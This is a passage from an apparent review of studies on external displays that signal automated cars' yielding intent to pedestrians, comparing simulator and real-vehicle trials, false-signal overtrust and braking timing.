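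The team then tested the three favourites in virtual reality with 32 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing. Participants walked on a platform that registered their steps. In the near lane, one vehicle in ten was automated. Only these vehicles ever stopped, although the researchers had told participants that any vehicle might. As an automated vehicle slowed, it showed nothing, a pulsing cyan light, the light with the word SLOWING, or the light with a standing figure. Once it had stopped, the light stayed on, the word changed to STOPPED and the figure changed to a walking one. In half the trials, the vehicle also announced aloud that it was slowing and then that it had stopped.

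| Visual signal | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt safety (−3 to 3) | Time from start of braking to stepping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 0.27 | 7.10 s |
| Light | 3.78 | 1.30 | 6.36 s |
| Light and word | 4.30 | 2.12 | 6.03 s |
| Light and symbol | 4.25 | 2.01 | 6.09 s |

People stepped into the road 0.7 to 1.1 seconds sooner with any of the visual signals. The word and the symbol raised trust and the feeling of safety well above the level for the light alone, but Xu and colleagues report no reliable difference in timing among the three signals. The number of times people stepped out before the car had fully stopped did not differ reliably either. In interviews, 22 of the 32 participants said they had relied mainly on the visual signals, and only three named the car's slowing. Their movements suggest that the signals mattered less than they said.

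The interviews also revealed problems with each design. Eight people found the light on its own hard to understand. Fourteen found the symbols unclear, especially the standing figure, although seven liked them for resembling traffic signs. A walking figure on a car is ambiguous because it is meant to describe the car's state but looks like the signal that tells people to walk. Xu and colleagues advise against symbols that resemble traffic signs. Fewer people criticized the text, but one participant pointed out that English is not the preferred language of some deaf people who sign, and another doubted that people could read it from a distance.

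Speech raised trust from 3.74 to 4.08 and perceived safety from 1.17 to 1.68, but had no measurable effect on when people stepped out. Only nine of the 16 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants could hear it properly. Two sign-language users heard a sound but could not make out the words, and could interpret it only when the car also displayed text. Another heard nothing while crossing but heard the message when the team replayed it through a headset afterward, and may have missed it the first time while concentrating on the car. The simulated street was also quiet, and several participants doubted that anyone would hear a talking car in real traffic.

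Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants gave similar ratings to hearing participants overall, but they looked at the car for longer (5.0 seconds against 3.3). Xu and colleagues attributed this to caution. The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were also 20 years older on average, so age could explain the difference just as well.

### Learning what a light means

If words are clearer but lights are easier to use across languages, one option is to teach people what the lights mean. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* tests this with 30 people in headsets, and *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* reports the same experiment. A strip of cyan light along the bottom of the windshield glows faintly while the car is driving on. When the car yields, one segment brightens and slides toward the pedestrian's side. Half the participants watched a three-minute video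 about the strip beforehand, and the other half had to work out its meaning themselves. Participants pressed a button, instead of walking, when they believed the car was yielding to them. Each met the yielding car eight times with the light and eight times without.

The light brought the button press forward by 0.48 seconds for people who had not seen the video and by 1.35 seconds for people who had. People also pressed about 0.11 seconds sooner with each further encounter, whether or not the car had a light, which adds up to 0.8 seconds between the first encounter and the eighth. For people who had not seen the video, this practice effect was therefore larger than the effect of the light.

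People who had seen the video also felt safer with the light from the first encounter. For the others, the light made no difference to felt safety at first, and they caught up only toward the end. According to the published estimates, the light's advantage among people who had not seen the video grew by 0.21 points per encounter on the seven-point scale. Falling ratings of the unlit car accounted for 0.13 of that, and rising ratings of the lit car for 0.08. People who had watched the video began by rating the unlit car 0.86 points lower than the others did.

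Once people knew what the yielding light meant, they felt less safe in front of the same car without it, even though it braked the same way. Each group had only 15 people, too few to detect anything but large differences between groups, so the experiment needs repeating. If the finding is right, teaching the public to look for a yielding light would make cars without one seem more threatening, including those that stop perfectly well.

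What people learn also depends on how often the signal is right. In the 2024 Leeds experiment, both signals sometimes came on in cars that were not yielding. Over the trials, participants took longer to start crossing in front of yielding cars that gave a signal. Those who crossed in front of cars that were only joining the queue started sooner than before, which was safer because these cars did not stop for them. Lee and colleagues interpret both changes as growing caution. They compare this with Sheppard and colleagues' finding that drivers in Malaysia, where turn signals are unreliable, pay more attention to how other cars move, while British drivers rely heavily on the signals. Instruction can also lead people to trust a signal too much. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had explained their light strip in advance to the participants who later stepped out in front of a car that did not stop.

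### The same light for drivers and cyclists

A car at an intersection may have a pedestrian, a cyclist and another driver watching it at once, and a separate signal for each would be confusing. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, therefore tested one signal on all three. Forty people, nearly all students or recent graduates in their twenties, took each role in turn in virtual reality. They walked freely as pedestrians, used a steering wheel and pedals as drivers and, as cyclists, rode a real bicycle on a stand with a fan to simulate wind. The automated car had a cyan light band on all four sides that blinked when the car was yielding.

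Each role had its own scene. Pedestrians crossed a two-lane road. Cyclists rode straight on while automated cars turned right across their path. Drivers turned left at an intersection without signs, where German law required them, an automated car and a human-driven car to each yield to one of the others. Some versions of each scene also included bystanders or another road user who cut across the participant's path.

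In every role, participants gave better ratings with the light. Felt safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3, and trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5. Mental effort fell from 10.2 to 7.8 on a 20-point scale. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve everybody.

Behavior was less uniform. With the light, drivers entered the intersection 1.3 seconds sooner, pedestrians took as long as without it, and cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer. The drivers' gain makes sense because motion gives no clue about who will go first in a deadlock. Pedestrians may have gained nothing because the signal came late. Several participants complained about its timing, and Colley and colleagues recommend that future signals start 3 to 5 seconds before the car arrives.

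The cyclists' delay is harder to interpret. In two of the three versions of the scene, they looked at the automated car more when it had the light, so perhaps they slowed down to read the light. Slowing down beside a car that is about to turn right could well be the safer choice. The bicycle simulator's brakes were also slow to respond, which may have made riders more cautious overall. Whatever the reason for the delay, the light did not help all road users in the same way.

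The ratings in this experiment probably overstate the light's benefit. Before each scene with the signal, participants read that the strip would blink as soon as the car intended to let them cross. Before each scene without it, they read that the cars would not communicate with them through a display. They therefore knew which version they were about to judge and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. At Leeds in 2022, participants saw the signals without explanation, mixed in with other trials, and the signals hardly changed how safe they felt. People who had not seen the video about the directional light also did not rate it as safer at first. Large gains in trust and felt safety seem to depend partly on telling people what the signal is for.

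### One car and one pedestrian

A signal also changes where people look. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, participants looked at the car for 4.7 seconds when it had no active signal, and spent about a fifth of that time on the blank display. With text or a symbol, they looked at the car for 3.7 to 3.8 seconds and spent about half of that time on the display. They may have found what they needed more quickly, or they may have been reading when they should have been watching how the car moved. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the car always did what its display indicated.

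Looking at the display also had no downside for the participants, because the two vehicles in the far lane disappeared early on and never came back. A real street might have a second car in that lane, and a person who has just read STOPPED on the first car would have to look for it.

The participants were also few and young. The two Leeds experiments, the directional-light study and *eHMI for All* had 140 people in total, with average ages between 25 and 28. They faced the same street repeatedly, and most could expect a car to stop on many trials. Older people are slower to cross and may judge an approaching car differently, so a second saved by a student in a headset is weak evidence of how older people would respond.

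Most scenes had only one waiting pedestrian, which especially limits what the experiment shows about the directional light. The light's sliding segment is meant to show whom the car is yielding to, but this is obvious when nobody else is there. The experiment therefore tested whether people can learn the light, but not whether its direction is useful. Other evidence about pointing lights is mixed. Dey and colleagues found that a windshield light indicating the pedestrian made people more willing to cross. Xu and colleagues' focus groups ranked a similar pointer last of the six designs and rated the mental effort of reading it at 15.9 on a 21-point scale, compared with 7 to 9 for the plain light, the symbol and the text.

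These pointers follow where a pedestrian is standing and do not respond to what that person wants to do, so someone waiting at the curb for a bus would get the same message as someone about to step into the road.

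## Experiments with early, wrong and competing signals

A signal is dangerous when a pedestrian acts on it and the car does not stop for them. The light may come on while the car is still at full speed, so that people step out before they can see it braking. The signal may also be false, or it may be true for one pedestrian but seen by another. Few researchers have tested these situations in experiments.

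### A green light before the car has stopped

Researchers at the University of Iowa put nearly 100 children aged 8 to 12, and a group of adults, on a virtual street where driverless cars approached along one lane. Some cars stopped, either gradually or abruptly. For one group of participants, a light on the car's roof turned from red to green while the car was still some way off, to show that it was yielding. For a second group, the light changed only when the car had stopped at the crossing. A third group saw no light.

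Children who saw the early light entered the road 1.5 seconds sooner on average than children who saw the late one (University of Iowa, 2024). In *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle*, Devi Subramanian, O'Neal and colleagues (2024) report that children who saw no light behaved much like those who saw the early one, and set off before the car had stopped. The late light changed what children did, because they waited for it. Adults also waited for the late light, but those who saw the early light entered the road sooner than those who saw no light.

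The early signal therefore added a risk for adults and failed to remove one that children were already taking, which the paper describes as "a concerning overreliance on gradual vehicle deceleration". This complicates the view that good braking is enough. Tian and colleagues recommended early braking because adults recognise it more reliably, but gradual braking also seems to lead children to enter the road while the car is still moving. Both age groups waited longer when the car stopped abruptly.

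Stepping out early is harmless if the car does stop, and it saves the pedestrian time. Jodie Plumert, a psychologist and the study's senior author, acknowledges this benefit but advises manufacturers to have the light come on only when the car has stopped. People will act on an earlier signal, she argues, because "people hate to wait".

Experience may strengthen the habit. In *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, 21 people came to three sessions on a closed site and held down a button while they felt safe to cross. As they gained experience, they felt safer crossing close to a yielding car that displayed its intent. They may have been learning to read the display correctly or to stop checking the car, and their responses would look the same in either case unless the display was wrong.

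### One false signal after eighteen true ones

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, a joint Delft and Leeds study, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) deliberately made the display wrong. Sixty students and university staff aged 18 to 35 took part in the Leeds projection room. In each trial, a car came around a corner at 48 km/h. It drove past in a third of the ordinary trials, and in the others it braked from 33 or 43 m away and stopped 3 m short. In three-quarters of those stops, a pulsing white band lit up around the car, one second before it began to brake for half the participants and one second after for the other half. The consent form stated that a lit band meant the car was yielding.

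The early band got people into the road sooner, as its designers intended. *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!* (Kaleefathullah, 2020), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports how far people had walked 7.5 seconds into each trial, when the car was still slowing to a stop. By the third block of trials, people facing an unlit car were on average within 30 cm of the curb. With the late band, they were 0.7 to 1.3 m into the road, and with the early band 1.8 to 2.5 m, around the middle of the 4.2 m lane.

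Each person had seen the light band 18 times, and it had been right every time. In the next trial, it lit when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept going at 48 km/h and reached the crossing 2.8 seconds later. Ten of the 28 people in the early group and nine of the 25 in the late group were on the road as it passed, or 36% of each group. The same 53 people had each encountered an unlit car that drove past 12 times, and they had been on the road in only about four of those 636 encounters. They stepped out because of the light, not because they were generally careless around virtual cars.

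The car hit only some of those 19 people. It was 1.9 m wide, so it would have missed someone who had taken only one step from the curb. The paper reports that it hit some of those who had gone more than a metre, but doesn't count them separately. The simulated car also didn't try to avoid anyone. A real car travelling at 48 km/h can stop in about 15 m once its brakes engage, so it could have avoided hitting many people who stepped out as soon as the light came on, if it had detected them. The 36% measures how many people relied on the light for their safety, which is more than a false light would injure.

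The figure excludes seven participants who, in more than six of 18 trials, walked in front of cars that weren't stopping. The researchers judged this behaviour unrealistic. But one young man excluded in the thesis said he always expects automated cars to stop for him in real life and had expected the same in the simulator. Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would reason this way, so excluding the man makes the data cleaner but also removes an example of the predicted reasoning.

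After every trial, participants rated their trust in the car from 1 to 10. The table uses the thesis's figures for trials with the light on, averaged over the two braking distances.

| Trust in the car | Light before braking | Light after braking |
|---|---|---|
| Last block before the first failure | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| First failure | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Next block, with the light correct again | 6.9 | 6.9 |
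| Second failure | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Trust fell sharply, then mostly recovered within a dozen trials. The early group had a larger lasting loss of trust, while the late group's smaller loss could be due to chance. Even after the failure, the early group trusted a yielding car more with its light on (6.9) than without (5.7).

Holländer and colleagues found a similar rebound in 2019, in a smaller virtual-reality study that Kaleefathullah summarises. Eighteen people each completed 12 trials, and one of the two groups saw signals that contradicted the car's behaviour, such as a green walking figure on a car that kept its speed. That group's trust and feeling of safety dropped sharply, then recovered straight away. Such a quick recovery means that people soon go back to relying on a signal that has just misled them.

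Kaleefathullah and colleagues repeated the failure 12 trials later. This time nobody in the early group was on the road, but five of the 25 people in the late group were, and all five had also been on the road during the first failure. The researchers had expected the early group to do worse. They suggest that the early group had learned to pause and check that the car was slowing, while the late group did not have time to pause and still benefit from the signal.

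The difference between the groups has another possible explanation. In both failures, the band lit at 38 m for everyone. The early group was used to seeing it light at about 46 or 56 m and the late group at about 21 or 31 m, so the false signal came later than usual for the early group and earlier than usual for the late group. The difference also rests on only five people, so the experiment is much better evidence that false signals draw people into the road than it is about which timing is safer.

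### A car that is stopping for something else

A light can mislead pedestrians even when the equipment works properly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give the example of a car that signals because it is yielding to another pedestrian farther down the road. Lee and colleagues created a similar situation when their car braked for a queue at a red light beyond the crossing point, since the light band and the flashing headlights came on whenever the car braked.

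Cars hit pedestrians 14 times in the 522 trials in which the cars were braking for the queue. Eleven of these collisions happened when the headlights flashed, which is 6% of the trials with that signal. The other three happened with the light band or no signal, which is under 1% of those trials. The same share of people, 57%, crossed in front of these cars with or without flashing headlights. But the flashing led more people to step out in the middle of the approach (17% against 11%), when the car was close but still moving.

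Five people accounted for all 14 collisions, so the 6% reflects a few individuals more than pedestrians in general. Lee and colleagues also excluded a sixth participant, whom the car hit in 17 of 18 such trials. Nine of the 11 headlight collisions came in the first or second misleading trial of a block, which suggests that people quickly learned to distrust the signal. They were wearing a headset, so they could learn this from collisions without being injured.

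In *A Virtual Reality Study on the Interaction Between Multiple Pedestrians*, Feng, Xu and colleagues had two people walk in the same virtual shared space at the same time, and found that a second person's presence significantly changed how people moved as they crossed. A pedestrian might therefore follow another person the car has signalled to, without looking at the signal.

### Streets where only some cars have signals

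If companies adopt displays, equipped and unequipped cars will drive in the same traffic for years. Yang, Sun and colleagues, in *Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk-warning eHMI penetration rates in vehicle platoons*, showed 24 people videos of lines of cars travelling at 30 or 36 km/h, with gaps of 2 to 6 seconds, and asked which gaps they would cross in. All, half or none of the cars had a display that warned how risky it was to cross, based on how soon the car would arrive.

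The researchers measured mental workload with a second task, in which participants had to notice rare events in a repetitive series. The brain responds to a rare event about a third of a second later, and this response is smaller when the main task takes up more attention. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how well they understood the traffic around them.

When every car had the display, people distinguished more sharply between short and long gaps than when none did, with no significant change in workload or awareness. When only half the cars had it, workload was higher and awareness lower than when all did, and people crossed less often in front of the equipped cars. Perhaps they assumed that the unequipped cars were safer because those cars gave no warning. By contrast, people who had learned to look for the directional light described earlier, which signaled yielding,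 felt less safe in front of a car without one. How people interpret a missing signal depends on whether the signal warns of danger or gives permission to cross, and in a mixed fleet either interpretation will often be wrong.

A simpler display might reduce the extra effort. *Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* (2025) compared a display with three levels of risk against displays with only one or two of them, again using videos and 24 people. People chose gaps better with the three-level version than with most of the others. A version that showed only the low-risk message did about as well and would be easier to learn. Neither experiment included cars that yielded, so the results concern how people choose gaps in moving traffic and provide little evidence about what they do when a car slows for them.

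### Linked cars and smart glasses

On a road with two lanes, a correct signal from the nearer car can still lead someone into the path of a car in the other lane. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an earlier study in which some participants, after seeing a positive signal from one car, failed to notice distracted drivers in the next lane. They propose linking the cars. Without the link, each driverless car projects a green crosswalk onto the road once it stops, whatever is happening in the other lane. With it, a single car projects the crosswalk for all of them, and the crosswalk stays red until the other lane is also safe.

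Thirty-two people tried both versions, and cars without displays, on a virtual two-way street. The nearer car always stopped, and in the far lane either a driverless car stopped, a human-driven car stopped or no car did. The linked signals made people feel safer and cross more cautiously. But the red crosswalk confused some participants and made them uncomfortable, which isn't surprising, since it combined a sign to cross with the colour for stop. Explaining the system beforehand only slightly changed how people perceived it.

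The linked version also stayed red in some trials when the far lane had gaps long enough to cross, as it might with a weak connection between cars. People may learn to ignore a signal that is often too cautious. Human-driven cars are a harder problem because most of them don't transmit their drivers' plans. The linked system has to judge from an approaching car's braking whether it will stop, which pedestrians already find difficult.

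Smart glasses could show each person only the signals that concern them. In *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (2026), Wilbrink and Oehl simulated such glasses for 40 people in a virtual shared space. Automated cars approached from the left and right at 20 km/h, and both, one or neither yielded. The glasses drew each car's planned path on the road in cyan, and a white line where the car would stop. Wilbrink and Oehl compared this display with a cyan light band that pulsed when the car was yielding.

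| Signal | Time until people set off, both cars yielding | Felt safety (1 to 7) | Mental workload (0 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 s | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Light band | 12.7 s | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Smart glasses | 11.5 s | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Both | 11.5 s | 6.1 | 4.4 |

The light band reduced workload when both cars yielded, but not when one yielded and the other drove on, which is when a pedestrian most needs help. The glasses helped in every case.

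The glasses worked under ideal conditions, however. The researchers drew the paths inside the same headset that displayed the street, so the lines always matched the cars, and a video had explained every signal beforehand. The stopping line was never wrong. People might rely on it even more than on a pulsing light because it is more specific. Wilbrink and Oehl recommend combining both signals because few people own such glasses. Everyone else would have only the band, which is weak when the cars do different things.

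### Would better timing or familiar signals solve it?

Supporters of displays can reply that drivers' own signals also mislead people, and nobody proposes to ban those. Lee and colleagues' experiment supports this, since the signal involved in the most collisions was the headlight flash that British drivers already use to let people go. Few collisions involved an unfamiliar light band that nobody had explained.

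But the comparison is unfair to drivers, because someone who flashes to let a pedestrian cross has usually seen that pedestrian, while the simulated car flashed every time it braked. The mistake was in the rule for switching the signal on. The light band followed the same rule and did less harm mainly because people ignored it, which is also why it helped them little when the car was yielding. In Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment, where people had been told what a light band meant, more than a third of them acted on it and stepped into the road in front of a car that wasn't slowing. People have to understand a signal to benefit from it, but understanding it also puts them at risk when it is wrong. Kaleefathullah and colleagues propose teaching the public that a lit car may be yielding to somebody else. That might help, but it would also weaken the signal for the person the car is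 yielding to.

The other reply is that designers can fix the timing. A small shift did not work. The share of people on the road at the first failure was 36% whether the band lit a second before braking began or a second after. Lighting it only once the car has stopped is more promising, because a car that never brakes would never light up, and both children and adults in the Iowa study waited for the late signal. But this gives up the strongest argument for displays, that they can show what the car will do before its motion reveals it. A light that comes on after the stop mostly confirms what an attentive adult can already see, and it does nothing about a second car in the next lane.

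An early light would therefore have to be right almost every time. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars sends 50 yielding signals each per day, one signal in 10,000 is false, and 36% of people step out when they see a false one. About two people a day would then step in front of a car that was not yielding to them. At one false signal in a million, it would be one person every eight weeks. Emergency braking would prevent some of the collisions. Hardware faults might well be rarer than that, but cars often brake for queues, driveways and other pedestrians. A light that came on each time would wrongly signal yielding to somebody on the curb far more often than once in 10,000.

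## Trials with real vehicles

The people at Leeds who stepped in front of a car showing a false light signal were in no danger, because the car was a projection. Researchers who use a real car have to remove the danger by putting a careful driver in it, keeping participants out of the road, or driving it very slowly. Each precaution makes the trial less realistic, and realism is the reason for using a real car.

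### Seat costumes, closed sites and automated cars

In a *Wizard-of-Oz trial*, a hidden human drives a vehicle that participants believe is driverless. The simplest disguise is a costume that makes the driver look like an empty seat. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one made from reinforced cardboard and real seat fabric, with a see-through slot in the headrest. The driver held the lower part of the steering wheel so that nobody outside could see their arms. The team drove the car around the University of Nottingham campus among people who did not know about the trial.

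Pedestrians in such a trial behave as they normally would, which no simulator can guarantee, but the researchers give up control. The Nottingham driver braked for whichever pedestrians were there, and the team did not record the car's speed or braking, so the car may have approached a little differently with one display than with another. The disguise was also imperfect. Of the 64 people who answered a survey afterwards, 33 believed the car was driving itself, 20 were unsure and 11 did not believe it.

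A closed site restores much of the control. *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial on a test track at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in Braunschweig. The researchers hid the driver of an electric Mercedes van behind blackout film and fixed a dummy antenna to the roof. A laser sensor at the roadside tracked the van and switched on the van's light at the same distance every time. Participants wore ear muffs so they could not hear the motor slowing the van. Only one participant doubted that the van was automated. But they knew they were in an experiment, and for ethical reasons the researchers warned them that the van would sometimes not stop.

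In trials with a hidden driver, a person still controls the braking. These trials can show how people respond to a car with no visible driver, but not how they respond to the way a particular company's software drives. An automated car avoids this problem and repeats its approach almost exactly. Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, used one at a crosswalk on a university campus in Alcalá de Henares, Spain, with a backup driver at the wheel and a supervisor in the back. The team had programmed the car to start braking at a fixed distance from the crosswalk rather than decide whether to stop for the pedestrian, so it would have stopped even if nobody had crossed.

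Other teams keep pedestrians safe by giving them plenty of time to cross. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) describes a trial in Japan in which the vehicle always took eight seconds to reach the crossing point. Someone walking at 0.5 m/s, the slowest pace in the pilot tests, would cross the 3.2 m in 6.4 seconds. A researcher at the roadside could also stop the vehicle by remote control. Soni and Fox had to hide pedestrians from their slow vehicle's route planner, which would otherwise have steered around them, so they relied mainly on a passenger who could cut the power.

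### Whether a signal makes people cross sooner

*Safety Implications of Automated Vehicles Providing External Communication to Pedestrians* (Wang, Motamedi and colleagues, 2019) reports a California trial of an LED panel more than a metre wide on the roof of a Ford. The panel showed words such as STOPPING, the hand and walking figure from American pedestrian signals, or a pair of animated eyes that opened to show that the car had seen the pedestrian. A driver disguised as a car seat approached three crosswalks without traffic lights on a university site at no more than 15 mph. Six people took part in a preliminary study and ten in the main one. They stayed at the roadside and pressed a key when they would have crossed.

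The panel made no significant difference to how long people took to decide. In the main study, the average was shortest for an ordinary car with a visible driver (9.1 seconds after they first looked at it) and longest for the car with the animated eyes (11.2 seconds). Participants most often said the car's speed had helped them decide. The eyes confused several of them (one asked, "You see me, so what?"), but they rated the words and symbols as useful.

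The distances in the procedure suggest that people relied little on the panel. Its message changed when the car was 47 m away, and the driver braked at 22 m. At 15 mph, this gave people more than three and a half seconds of notice before the car slowed. If the driver kept to that plan, the average participant still waited until three to five seconds after the braking began. An earlier American trial, which Wang and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. Clamann and colleagues compared a van that displayed crossing advice, one that displayed its speed and one with a blank screen, and found no significant difference. Only 12% of their participants said a display had influenced them.

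In the German trial, by contrast, pedestrians started crossing about a second sooner when the van had a pulsing light. The van approached at 30 km/h from the pedestrian's right, where it had priority, and stopped 7.5 m short. A cyan light band under the windshield was off, steadily lit to show only that the van was automated, or pulsing from 27.5 m away to show that it would yield. Each of the 43 participants experienced every combination of light and braking once and walked across the 5.2 m wide road. On average, they started walking 1.52 seconds after the braking began when the band pulsed, 2.50 seconds when it was off and 2.66 seconds when it was steady.

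Lau and colleagues describe two other German trials. In Loew and colleagues (2022), 30 people crossed in front of a car with a hidden driver, this time where the pedestrian had priority. People set off significantly earlier when a light band pulsed to show that the car would yield than when there was no signal. In Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020), a car started braking 25 m away and stopped at 7 m. Participants felt safer with a light. On average, they set off earliest with a light that showed intent and latest without one, but the differences in timing could have been due to chance.

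In a trial in Spain, the signal's effect depended on how the car braked. An LED strip on the car's bumper glowed red while the car cruised at 30 km/h and turned green when it began to brake. The 32 participants stood with their backs to the road until a researcher told them to turn and walk to the crosswalk. The car did not stop on its first approach, so that participants would not assume it always yielded. It stopped on the other four, braking either gently from 40 m (0.86 m/s²) or more firmly from 20 m (1.73 m/s²), with the strip on or off.

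The researchers recorded how far away the car was when each person entered its lane. When the car braked gently, people entered while it was farther away if the strip was on. When it braked more firmly, the strip made no measurable difference to that distance, although people reported more confidence that the car would yield. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the risk people perceive in a car's motion outweighs the information from a light.

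That may be right, but the firmer braking in Spain was the same as the "early" braking in Germany, where the pulsing light led people to start crossing 1.1 seconds earlier. Both vehicles slowed from 30 km/h to a stop over 20 m. The German van, however, stopped 7.5 m short of the pedestrian, so τ̇ (the rate at which its time to arrival changed) was about −0.31 when the braking began. For a Spanish pedestrian walking 2 m beyond the car's stopping point, it was about −0.45, close to the −0.5 at which a car can only just stop in time. The German researchers had also told participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the van would yield, which encouraged them to act on the light. In Spain, people walked up to the crosswalk and chose when to cross.

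### Early and late braking

In the German trial, half the stops began 27.5 m from the pedestrian, at 1.73 m/s², and half began at 20 m, at 2.77 m/s². The researchers timed people from when the van began to brake, and by that measure people set off sooner after late braking. This seems to contradict the advice from simulator studies that cars should brake early, but a van that braked late had already travelled another 7.5 m, which took 0.9 seconds. The last column of the table adds that time to the late-braking figures, so that all the figures start when the van was 27.5 m away.

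| Light band | Early braking | Late braking, from start of braking | Late braking, from 27.5 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 3.06 s | 1.94 s | 2.84 s |
| Pulsing | 1.96 s | 1.08 s | 1.98 s |

On this measure, late braking loses most of its advantage. With the band off, people set off about 0.2 seconds sooner after late braking, and with the band pulsing, the timing of braking made no difference. Tian and colleagues found in a simulator that late braking tended to keep people on the curb, but their car stopped 2.5 m from the participant. The German van left three times as much room, so even its late stop was probably easy to recognise.

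The Spanish results favour early, gentle braking more clearly, since people entered the lane when the car was farther away if it braked this way, with or without the light. Lau and colleagues describe another real-car trial, by Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2020), in which participants reported their willingness to cross but never crossed. They were more willing when a light showing intent came with early or gentle braking than when the car braked aggressively.

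Early braking also kept the German light consistent with the van's motion. The band always began to pulse at 27.5 m, so when the van braked late, the light came on 0.9 seconds before the van slowed. Seven of the 43 participants set off during that time, in front of a van still travelling at 30 km/h. If it had kept going, it would have reached them in 3.3 seconds or less, while someone walking at 1.2 m/s needs 4.3 seconds to cross the road. Because the van was real, overtrust also occurs outside studies that use headsets and projections. The seven acted reasonably, since the researchers had explained the signal and it was always correct. Participants rated their trust in the pulsing van at 5.8 out of 7 when it braked early and 5.2 when it braked late.

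### People who have not learned the signal

The German and Spanish teams both explained their lights beforehand, and the Germans also gave participants five practice approaches. Companies can't do that for everyone on a street. At the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, Rossi Alvarez, Klauer and Grove tested how people manage without an explanation (*Allusion Project Overview*). On a closed network of test streets, forty people aged 18 to 59 met two cars whose drivers were disguised as car seats. The cars had white or teal light bars in the windshield or the grille. A steady bar meant the car was driving, a bar that moved from the outside in meant it was yielding, and a blinking bar meant it was about to set off. Participants stayed off the road and stepped into a marked box to show when they would have crossed.

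It took people more than 12 exposures to begin to understand the patterns. After 16 exposures, 25 of the 40 people could identify all three. Only 6 could in the next trial and 14 in the one after, which suggests that recognising the lights depended on the scene as well as on practice. Two cars at once made the patterns harder to recognise. People looked back and forth between the cars and missed the brief blinking pattern, and some mistook the bar in the grille for decoration.

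Participants were willing to cross in 78% to 87% of trials, and the position, colour and thickness of the light bar made no significant difference. But Rossi Alvarez and colleagues did not test a car without a bar, so we cannot tell from this trial whether the bars changed anyone's decision. When asked whether they would have decided differently without the lights, 12 participants agreed, 18 disagreed and 10 were neutral. The researchers propose a second study with human-driven cars for comparison.

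Pedestrians in Nottingham had even less reason to look for a signal, because they were walking to lectures or lunch. The car passed three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing, and gave way to everyone. On some circuits it had no active display. On others, it showed a smiling face with the words "I'm giving way", a picture of a car with the words "Giving way", or an abstract moving light meant to suggest an eye. Of the 18 people who rated the abstract eye, 15 found it unclear.

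Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 25 (58%) had not noticed the car's display until after they decided whether to cross, and only 10 (23%) said it had influenced them. When the researchers asked what information mattered most in deciding whether to cross, the car's speed made up 40% of answers, its distance 29% and the display 16%. Yet when they asked what a future driverless car should communicate, most answers were explicit signals, such as gestures, lights and sounds.

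These survey percentages come from a small group who chose to answer, while the cameras recorded 520 pedestrians. Some may have filled in the survey well after crossing. Drivers must already give way at zebra crossings, so a message that the car was giving way added little. This is still the recent trial closest to ordinary life, and most people waiting to cross decided without the display.

Teaching people one signal can also change how they interpret other lights. In Germany, participants rated the van's behaviour as less safe when the band was steadily lit (4.4 out of 7) than when it was off (4.9), and as safest when the band pulsed (5.7). They knew that a yielding van could pulse, so they may have interpreted a steady light as a refusal to yield. Marker lamps, which carry the same message as the steady band, could be misread in the same way. This would be most concerning if some cars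 pulsed and others had only a steady lamp. The result is less relevant to streets where every car has the same plain marker and nobody expects it to pulse.

### Why results from simulators and roads differ

Reviewers report clear benefits from displays in virtual reality but mixed results from physical prototypes. The real-car trials in the table do not fit this pattern neatly.

| Trial | People | What participants did | Signal explained first? | Effect on when people crossed |
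|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 in the main study | Pressed a key | Apparently not | No significant difference |
| Lau and colleagues | 43 | Crossed the road | Yes, with practice | About 1 second earlier with the pulsing light |
| Izquierdo and colleagues | 32 | Crossed the road | Yes | Earlier with gentle braking only |
| Rossi Alvarez and colleagues | 40 | Stepped into a marked box | No | No difference between light bars, and no unlit car |
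| Large and colleagues | 43 surveyed who were waiting to cross | Crossed as usual | No | 10 said the display had influenced them |

Real danger is a common explanation for why people wait until the car slows. It probably matters, but trials with real vehicles contain too little of it to explain most of the difference. The Spanish result with firmer braking fits this explanation. So does the earlier comparison by Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler, in which people misread a virtual car far less often when they had to walk than when they pressed a button. But the Californian participants waited for the car to slow even though they were never going to step into the road. The Germans did step in front of a moving van, and the light made them quicker. Participants also know that somebody is protecting them, and the three who tested the passenger in Soni and Fox's experiment said they would otherwise have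 been less aggressive.

Sample size explains more of the difference in results. Real vehicles are slow to reset, so each person completes only a few approaches. The Spanish trial recorded 160 approaches to pedestrians and the German one 344, while the 2022 Leeds experiment on headlights and a light band had 5,760 trials. The German figures imply that the effect of braking style on when people set off varied by roughly 0.7 to 1 second from person to person. If the spread was one second, the average effect is uncertain by about 0.15 seconds in the German trial, which had 43 people, and 0.3 seconds in the Californian one, which had ten. The 0.2-second gain from the light band at Leeds would be hard to detect in the German trial and impossible to detect in the Californian one. A one-second gain should be detectable in both if people's times varied equally, but they probably varied more in California,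 where even a two-second gap between conditions was not significant.

A study with low statistical power can miss a real benefit, but on average the results of such studies should still lean toward one. The results of Faas and colleagues did, with people setting off earliest when a light showed intent. In California, people responded soonest to the ordinary car with no panel. With only ten participants, that could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the study missed a benefit.

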